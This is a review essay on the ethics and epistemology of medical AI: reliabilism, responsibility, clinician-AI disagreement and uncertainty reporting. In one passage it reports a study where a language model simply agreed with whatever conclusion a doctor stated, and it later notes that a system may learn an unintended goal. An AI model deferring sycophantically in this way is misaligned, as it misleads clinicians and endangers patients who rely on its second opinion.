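Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, welcomed the reliabilist approach but thought that Durán and Jongsma underrated transparency because they confused different kinds of opacity. In machine learning, opacity traditionally means a mismatch between calculations over very many variables and the way people reason. Mishra saw no reason why explanation tools could not overcome this mismatch. The reply does not mention Mishra.

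*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses a distinction from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Experts may be unable to say how the training data produced a model's settings, or why the model gives a particular output for a particular input. A tool could help explain the output without explaining the training. If it shows that a skin cancer classifier reacted to a ruler lying beside the mole, the doctor still cannot follow the whole computation but has a good reason to doubt that diagnosis. Mishra's objection therefore seems right, at least for explanations that expose errors.

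### Responsibility for mistakes

Some ethicists argue that black-box AI creates a responsibility gap, because doctors cannot be responsible for results they cannot explain. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors already use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and are still responsible for mistakes. They also point out that people accept after-the-fact explanations from human decision-makers, and doubt that AI should have to meet a higher standard.

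The MRI comparison shows that an individual doctor need not understand a machine, but not that nobody needs to, since engineers understand MRI scanners. Aspirin is a closer comparison, because doctors used it long before anyone knew how it worked. Véliz and colleagues mention aspirin but add that its mechanism stays the same, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information.

In *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, Lang accepts computational reliabilism and agrees that doctors need not be programmers, but he worries about what happens after a mistake. Hospitals normally reduce errors by finding the cause of a mistake and changing the system to prevent it from recurring. They may be unable to do this if the cause lies inside a black box. A hospital might know that its software is 97% accurate and have no way to protect the remaining 3% of patients.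 Retraining may help, but it may take many repetitions of the same mistake and may never correct the flaw.

Durán and Jongsma reply that responsibility includes preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards. In their view, doctors should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable, understand the quality of the input data and notice when their own skills decline. Durán and Jongsma cite a paper they wrote with the philosopher Martin Sand, *Responsibility beyond design* (Sand, Durán and Jongsma, 2022), which adds a duty to monitor whether the system is becoming less accurate.

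This only partly answers Lang. A doctor who rejects an implausible dose protects that patient, but the software may make the same error in another hospital where nobody notices. If the errors cluster around one type of scanner or one group of patients, hospitals can stop using the software in those cases without inspecting the algorithm. But if the errors have no visible pattern, Lang is right that neither the doctor nor the hospital can promise they will not happen again.

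The duty to monitor accuracy is a better answer to another objection from Véliz and colleagues, that a reliable algorithm may not stay reliable. They imagine one that diagnoses the severity of cancer and has learned, correctly, that patients near a toxic factory are at higher risk. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still factors it in and overestimates the severity of these patients' cancers. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have caused harm. The mistake can't be seen in an individual patient, because nobody knows what would have happened without surgery. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials, and none of the four indicators, can expose such overtreatment.

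They are right that routine monitoring could miss it. But validation could include a trial, since a trial is one way of comparing a system with experimental data. The example is a better argument for repeated and stricter validation than against computational reliabilism.

Véliz and colleagues also warn of automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate the reliability of decision-support systems, and wonder whether transparency would protect against it. Durán and Jongsma hope that training will. The philosopher Thomas Grote suggested in *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know* that systems should report how uncertain they are about each result. Durán and Jongsma accept this as an additional indicator of reliability, useful alongside others. Jongsma returned to the idea of admitting uncertainty in *Computer Says*, a later editorial on epistemic humility written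 with Starke and Drogt.

### Rare but serious errors

Durán has since continued to develop the theory alone. Durán (2025), *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, responds to an objection from Humphreys, who had favoured a form of reliabilism. Humphreys argued that a single terrible error can be reason enough to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán's example is facial recognition software with an excellent record that identifies the wrong person as a crime suspect. For dose-AI, the equivalent would be a fatal overdose after thousands of correct doses.

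Durán takes the objection seriously and argues that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability is missing, incorrect or inadequate. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds after launch because a number in its guidance software was too large for the space available. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4 without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but that record was evidence about a different rocket. Formal verification would have caught the problem.

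This diagnosis of Ariane 5 is helpful, but after any disaster one could say that some indicator must have been missing, which would protect the theory from every counterexample. To avoid this, a hospital would need to know, before using dose-AI, which indicators it requires and how strong each must be.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, does not provide such a list but groups the indicators into three types: an algorithm's technical performance, its grounding in scientific knowledge and practice, and its acceptance after debate among researchers and others. He concedes that he has no complete account of how to rank indicators or what to do when they conflict.

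The chapter makes clear that computational reliabilism requires more than accuracy. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote had grouped the 2021 paper with views on which "accuracy trumps explainability". Durán discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Durán argues that this score did not justify believing that a person was a criminal, because the network took no account of anything known about crime, including the laws that define it.

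In medicine, the requirement to fit existing knowledge could be a disadvantage, since an algorithm may find a real pattern that nobody has explained yet. But Durán allows that researchers could come to accept an unexplained drug recommendation after clinical trials and comparison with what they know about the disease.

The 2021 paper drew further criticism in May 2026. *Response* (2026), subtitled "On misconceptions in the ethical assessment of medical AI", calls the paper's foundations "technically unsound and ethically unhelpful". According to this critique, Durán and Jongsma treat AI as a single thing, confuse unexplained correlations with opacity and neglect the methods that statisticians and economists use to handle uncertainty and infer causes. *Response* recommends rigorous validation, transparent performance measures and proper methods of causal inference.

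The complaint about neglected methods has some basis, as Durán and Jongsma give verification and validation only a couple of sentences. But validation and performance measures provide evidence of reliability without anyone having to inspect a system's inner workings, so the two sides are closer on those points than the critique's tone suggests.

Causal inference is a more substantial difference. Durán describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, which was statistically accurate but reflected differences in the care patients received. Validation against past records would have confirmed the prediction, but a hospital that then sent patients with asthma home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

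## How doctors should work with AI systems

A doctor can have good evidence that an AI system is reliable and still not know what to do when its output contradicts her judgement. Jongsma's Vidi project is about working with AI in such situations. NWO funded 97 of 551 applications in the 2023 round, according to the University of Amsterdam's *NWO Vidi grants for 12 UvA and Amsterdam UMC researchers* (2023). Each grant is worth up to 800,000 euros over five years, according to UMC Utrecht.

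Medical writers often describe doctors and AI systems as collaborating, and Jongsma wants to know what that means. When she won the grant, she asked whether the relationship was like that between a boss and an employee, a police officer and a police dog, or two equals. The answer affects who should defer to whom. A boss can ignore an employee's advice, but an officer follows the dog because it can smell what the officer can't. In her 2026 interview with UMC Utrecht, she added that collaboration between people can fail, so its advantages must depend on certain conditions. The project aims to identify those conditions for collaboration with AI.

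### Accuracy, efficiency and claims of superiority

In *Why we should not mistake accuracy of medical AI for efficiency*, Jongsma, Sand and Milota (2024) criticise researchers and policymakers for often inferring from an AI system's accuracy alone that it will save doctors time. Even when the software is accurate, specialists have to keep labelling images for it and stay able to read scans without it, while technical staff maintain it and watch for errors. A hospital with accurate scan-reading software might also start using it on more patients, which would create more work. Email had a similar effect, since it is faster than post but people now spend more time on it than they ever spent on letters.

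Trust also matters, because doctors will miss the software's mistakes if they trust it too much and order unnecessary tests if they trust it too little. Jongsma and colleagues therefore want researchers to distinguish effectiveness (getting more done) from efficiency (using fewer resources).

The argument shows that an accurate system does not necessarily make work more efficient, but it does not settle whether a particular system saves time. The extra work of building a system also counts for less than the work of checking and maintaining it, because developers build it once and can spread that labour over many hospitals, while each hospital has to check and maintain its own installation for as long as it uses the software.

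Jongsma also co-wrote *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* (Drogt, Milota and colleagues, 2024), which offers guidance for authors, editors and peer reviewers on studies that compare AI with physicians. The paper judged the evidence for many claims of superiority unconvincing or poorly reported, and the claims themselves often vague and made with too little attention to context.

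Since then the evidence for such claims has grown. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists studies in which language models did better than physicians at diagnosis, at choosing tests with cost in mind and at recommending treatment. One of the systems, AMIE, did so in simulated exams, so the guidance's point about context still applies. But it would now be a mistake to dismiss all claims of AI superiority as hype.

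In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed stored images of the ear, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and were correct in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were correct in 33.

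| Clinicians | Disagreements with the AI | Accepted its diagnosis | Correct when they rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 76 | 50 (66%) | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 187 | 157 (84%) | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 236 | 188 (80%) | 8 of 48 |

Across all 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's output and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, a net gain of 338, or 26% of assessments. Even the professors were wrong more often than right when they rejected the AI's diagnosis. However, this was a retrospective study, not a trial. Each image had a correct answer, and no patient's treatment depended on the assessments.

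### A disagreement over a small blood clot

Jongsma's most detailed work on disagreement concerns a treatment decision, and such decisions often have no single correct answer. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) defines a disagreement as a case in which the AI system's output differs from the clinician's preferred course of action. Giorgia Pozzi and Martin Sand both work at TU Delft.

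In their hypothetical case, a 75-year-old comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the digestive tract. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Untreated lung clots can kill up to 30% of patients, but clots this small may not need treatment, and blood thinners could cause another bleed. The evidence is mixed, and guidelines allow the doctor some discretion.

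The doctor, whom Pozzi and colleagues call Dr Parker, wants to monitor the patient closely and give no medication. An imaginary AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. It has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as clinicians.

Dr Parker could defer to PE-TER. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch hold that a doctor who takes her duties as a knower seriously will follow an AI system with greater knowledge than hers, although they worry that this could make medicine less centred on the patient. Pozzi and colleagues reply that PE-TER and Dr Parker have different information. PE-TER can compare the patient with many earlier ones, but Dr Parker can see how the patient is doing and hears that the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding. She must also explain the decision.

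They add, citing the 2024 guidance, that claims about AI's accuracy are often inflated. This is the part of their argument most likely to become outdated. They don't need it, because even a system that predicted clots better than any doctor could not account for how much this patient dreads another bleed unless someone entered that information.

A bigger problem is that the case doesn't make clear which data PE-TER has. It can tailor its advice to patients with a high risk of bleeding, yet at one point Pozzi and colleagues have it compare this patient with "comparatively stable and overall healthy" people. If PE-TER lacked the bleeding history, Dr Parker has a simple reason to discount its advice. If it had the history, the disagreement is about how to weigh a bleed against a clot, and knowing about the earlier bleed gives her no advantage. She should therefore first check which data the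 system used. Missing information causes disagreements in practice, too. The review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* reports that teams of cancer specialists overruled guideline-based AI advice because of other illnesses, earlier side effects or patients' preferences that were missing from the AI's data.

Dr Parker could instead overrule PE-TER. The EU's AI Act, the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association all call for humans to be able to do this. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules rarely specify when overruling is appropriate, and that a doctor who dismisses the output loses whatever it could have contributed. Their example of harm from overruling is a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, which seriously injured five people after staff overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that similar medical cases are poorly documented.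 The ear study provides more relevant evidence, since 71 wrong diagnoses followed rejected AI advice, although the AI may also have been wrong in some of those cases.

Pozzi and colleagues go too far in objecting to the rules themselves. A doctor who can overrule a system may also follow it in part, and the AI Act does not prevent this. They also grant that patients may find AI more acceptable if a human has the final say. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a survey experiment, supports this but suggests that performance can matter more. A clinician's involvement raised the chance that people would choose a visit by about 18 percentage points, while an AI that performed above specialist level raised it by 32.5.

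The last option is to ask a colleague. The ethicists Kempt and Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must get another physician's opinion whenever an AI system contradicts her diagnosis. Doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility with each other, which they cannot do with software. Pozzi and colleagues reply that lung clots need prompt treatment and that the second doctor might recommend yet another treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots.

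The point about time would be strong if the clot were massive, but it is weak here. Dr Parker wants to monitor the patient without medication, so she must think a delay is safe, and she could call a colleague in the meantime.

### The case against a standard protocol

Pozzi and colleagues argue that deferring, overruling and asking for a second opinion all rest on four mistaken assumptions:

- Doctors should always resolve their disagreements with AI.
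- Epistemic authority, meaning superior standing as a source of knowledge, should settle the matter.
- Cases in which the doctor and the AI agree are unproblematic.
- A disagreement puts the doctor and the AI in opposition to each other.

Their objection to authority depends on a definition by the philosopher Keren, in which an authority's word is a reason to disregard other evidence. Dr Parker would ignore what the patient told her if she treated PE-TER as an authority in this sense, and she would gain nothing from PE-TER if she treated herself as one. The objection works less well against a weaker kind of authority, in which a source with a better record is given more weight.

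Instead, Pozzi and colleagues want doctors to ask where the disagreement comes from. PE-TER's and Dr Parker's recommendations may be based on different evidence, different weightings of the same evidence or different priorities among values. As with the antibiotics for preterm babies, both recommendations may be cautious, since one avoids a dangerous clot and the other a dangerous bleed. In response to the disagreement, Dr Parker might repeat a test, look for more evidence or refer the patient to a specialist. She might also settle on a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment.

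They conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement, because the causes vary too much and both sides may be wrong, or right for different reasons. They accept that deferring, overruling or asking a colleague may each be appropriate in some cases, but leave more explicit criteria to future research.

Dr Parker cannot wait for those criteria. She also cannot stay neutral while she considers the disagreement, because the patient goes without blood thinners in the meantime, and she already preferred to withhold them. If she had wanted to give the drug and PE-TER had recommended monitoring, the same delay would have meant following PE-TER's recommendation.

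The short course could also be worse than either original plan. Suppose, with invented figures, that the options carried these risks of serious harm:

| Option | Harm from a clot | Harm from bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Short course | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| Monitoring only | 6% | 1% | 7% |

The short course falls between the other options on each risk but has the highest total risk. With other figures it could be the best choice, so Dr Parker needs a medical reason for choosing it, beyond its being a compromise between her view and the software's recommendation. If PE-TER did not have the patient's bleeding history, moving towards its recommendation may give weight to a mistake.

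*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a 2026 law paper, calls for a structured procedure for such conflicts, though it too makes the choice of method depend on the clinical context. Such a procedure could require Dr Parker to check what data PE-TER used, ask the patient, call a colleague if there is time, decide by a fixed deadline and record her reasons. Pozzi and colleagues are right that a rule which always favours one side would fail in some cases, but a procedure need not favour either side. If the causes of disagreement vary, that is a reason to have a procedure that begins by looking for the cause.

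Without a procedure, doctors may defer to an AI tool because it is less trouble than overruling it. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes an endocrinologist who believes a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. To overrule the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. Accepting its output could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Toro-Tobon argues that this kind of oversight shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and is not a dependable safeguard.

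Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, written after a roundtable in Oxford in May 2025, leave open whether doctors should tell patients when they disagree with an AI system. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns that patients cannot reasonably decide between a doctor and an AI system when they cannot assess either. But patients can still say whether they fear a bleed more than a clot. Dr Parker's patient has expressed worry about bleeding, which counts in favour of monitoring unless the clot is more dangerous than she thinks.

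### When the doctor and the AI agree

The criticism of the third assumption, that agreement is unproblematic, goes back to *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand's earlier reply to Kempt and Nagel (2022). Kempt and Nagel had argued that a doctor needs to justify her diagnosis further when a second opinion contradicts it, but not normally when it confirms it. Jongsma and Sand replied that agreement needs justification too. Two doctors may reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they can find out only by comparing their reasons. An opaque AI system does not provide reasons to compare, so a doctor who treats its output as confirmation has to explain why.

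Jongsma and Sand then used this point to criticize the rule of disagreement. If agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, the rule should require another physician in both cases. AI would then make diagnosis slower, which they considered a possible reason to reject the rule. They suggested making AI easier to interpret and training doctors to monitor it.

They are right that agreement can mislead, but this does not mean that agreements and disagreements should be treated the same way. Suppose that a doctor is right about a yes-or-no diagnosis in 80% of cases and an AI system in 90%, and that their errors are independent. They will agree in 74% of cases and both be wrong in 2%, so fewer than 3% of their agreements will be mistaken. When they disagree, the AI will be wrong 31% of the time and the doctor 69%. A hospital with few colleagues to spare should therefore have them review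 mainly the cases where the doctor and the AI disagree.

This calculation depends on the errors being independent, and often they are not. In *Who Does What?*, researchers asked a language model for a second opinion and told it what a doctor had concluded. For six reports, the model agreed with the doctor whether the stated conclusion was positive or negative, so its agreement was no evidence that the conclusion was correct. It would help if the doctor and the system each reached a judgement before seeing the other's.

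Agreement can also make doctors more confident. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, one clinician who had decided against giving fluids was reassured to see that most others had done the same. However, participants often denied that such information affected their decisions. Cardiologists interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* said they would trust or rely on the system if it confirmed their view. The 2026 article uses Rosenbacke and colleagues' term "false confirmation" for cases in which a doctor and an AI system agree but are both wrong.

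However, clinicians can also introduce errors when they reconsider a diagnosis. In the ear study, they changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, and 33 of those correct diagnoses had matched the AI's output.

The 2026 article extends the 2022 reply from diagnosis to treatment. It also describes disagreement as potentially useful, whereas the reply was mostly about what doctors have to justify.

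### AI systems that show their limits

If disagreement can be a sign of uncertainty, it would help if software showed how uncertain its output is, as Starke and colleagues propose in their editorial in the August 2026 issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*. They argue that developers can design systems that encourage epistemic humility in doctors, meaning a readiness to acknowledge and share the limits of what one knows. A system might point out missing data, refer to recent research or prompt the doctor to justify a decision. Starke and colleagues do not think that AI itself can have this virtue, since it has no knowledge or self-awareness.

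The editorial proposes that a system's output include calibrated probabilities and a "scope boundary". Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80 of every 100 diagnoses given a probability of 80% turn out to be correct. A scope boundary is a notice that a recommendation also requires something the system does not have, such as the patient's own experience of illness. PE-TER could show a notice that it has no information about the patient's fear of bleeding.

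Probabilities are easier to apply to diagnoses than to treatments. A scan can show whether there is a clot, but no later test can confirm that a full dose was "80% right", because the right dose depends partly on how much the patient minds each risk. PE-TER would be more useful if it gave separate estimates for clots and bleeding under each treatment. Dr Parker could then see whether she disagreed with its predictions or with how it weighed them.

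The scope boundary also has a weakness, because developers can only program notices about the kinds of missing information they have thought of, and some errors will come from things they did not foresee. If the same notice appears with every recommendation, doctors will probably stop reading it. Starke and colleagues recognise that too much caution can mislead. They want a system's expressed confidence to match the evidence, so it should express certainty when the evidence justifies it. The editorial presents no test of whether these designs improve decisions.

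### The Value Alignment in Medical AI lab

Jongsma now leads a larger project, Value Alignment in Medical AI (VAMAI). It began with seed funding from EWUU and later won a place in NWO's programme of ELSA Labs, which study the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI in practice. The project's total budget is 2.3 million euros, according to EWUU.

The early plan was about trust in medical AI. In an interview with EWUU, Jongsma asked how this trust arises, when it is justified and what it means for the doctor-patient relationship. The Dutch Patient Federation was a partner from that stage, and she wanted patients to help write up solutions as well as test them. EWUU reported that the Dutch AI coalition NL AIC gave the plan a label for meeting its criteria for ELSA research.

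The funded consortium brings together UMC Utrecht, Utrecht University and TU Eindhoven. Its members in Eindhoven are Panos Markopoulos and Martijn Willemsen. Two Utrecht psychologists, Leendert van Maanen and Baptist Liefooghe, lead the work on trust, according to Utrecht University's *Leendert van Maanen and Baptist Liefooghe join grant-awarded ELSA Lab*. The lab plans to turn its findings into practical guidance for inclusive, patient-driven AI.

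AI researchers often use "alignment" for the technical problem of making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Jongsma uses "value alignment" more broadly, for the question "How can we make the technology do things that are valuable to us?" She says the term is common in engineering but new in medical practice.

A system can succeed in the technical sense but fail in Jongsma's. If developers built PE-TER to prevent deaths from clots, it could do exactly that and still give poor advice to a patient who would rather accept a small risk of a clot than another bleed. Conversely, developers might choose a goal that patients share, but the system might learn to pursue a different one.

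The "us" in Jongsma's question includes people who may want different things. She planned to work with patients, health professionals, insurers and technology companies. An insurer might value software that shortens consultations, while a patient might want that time to talk to the doctor.
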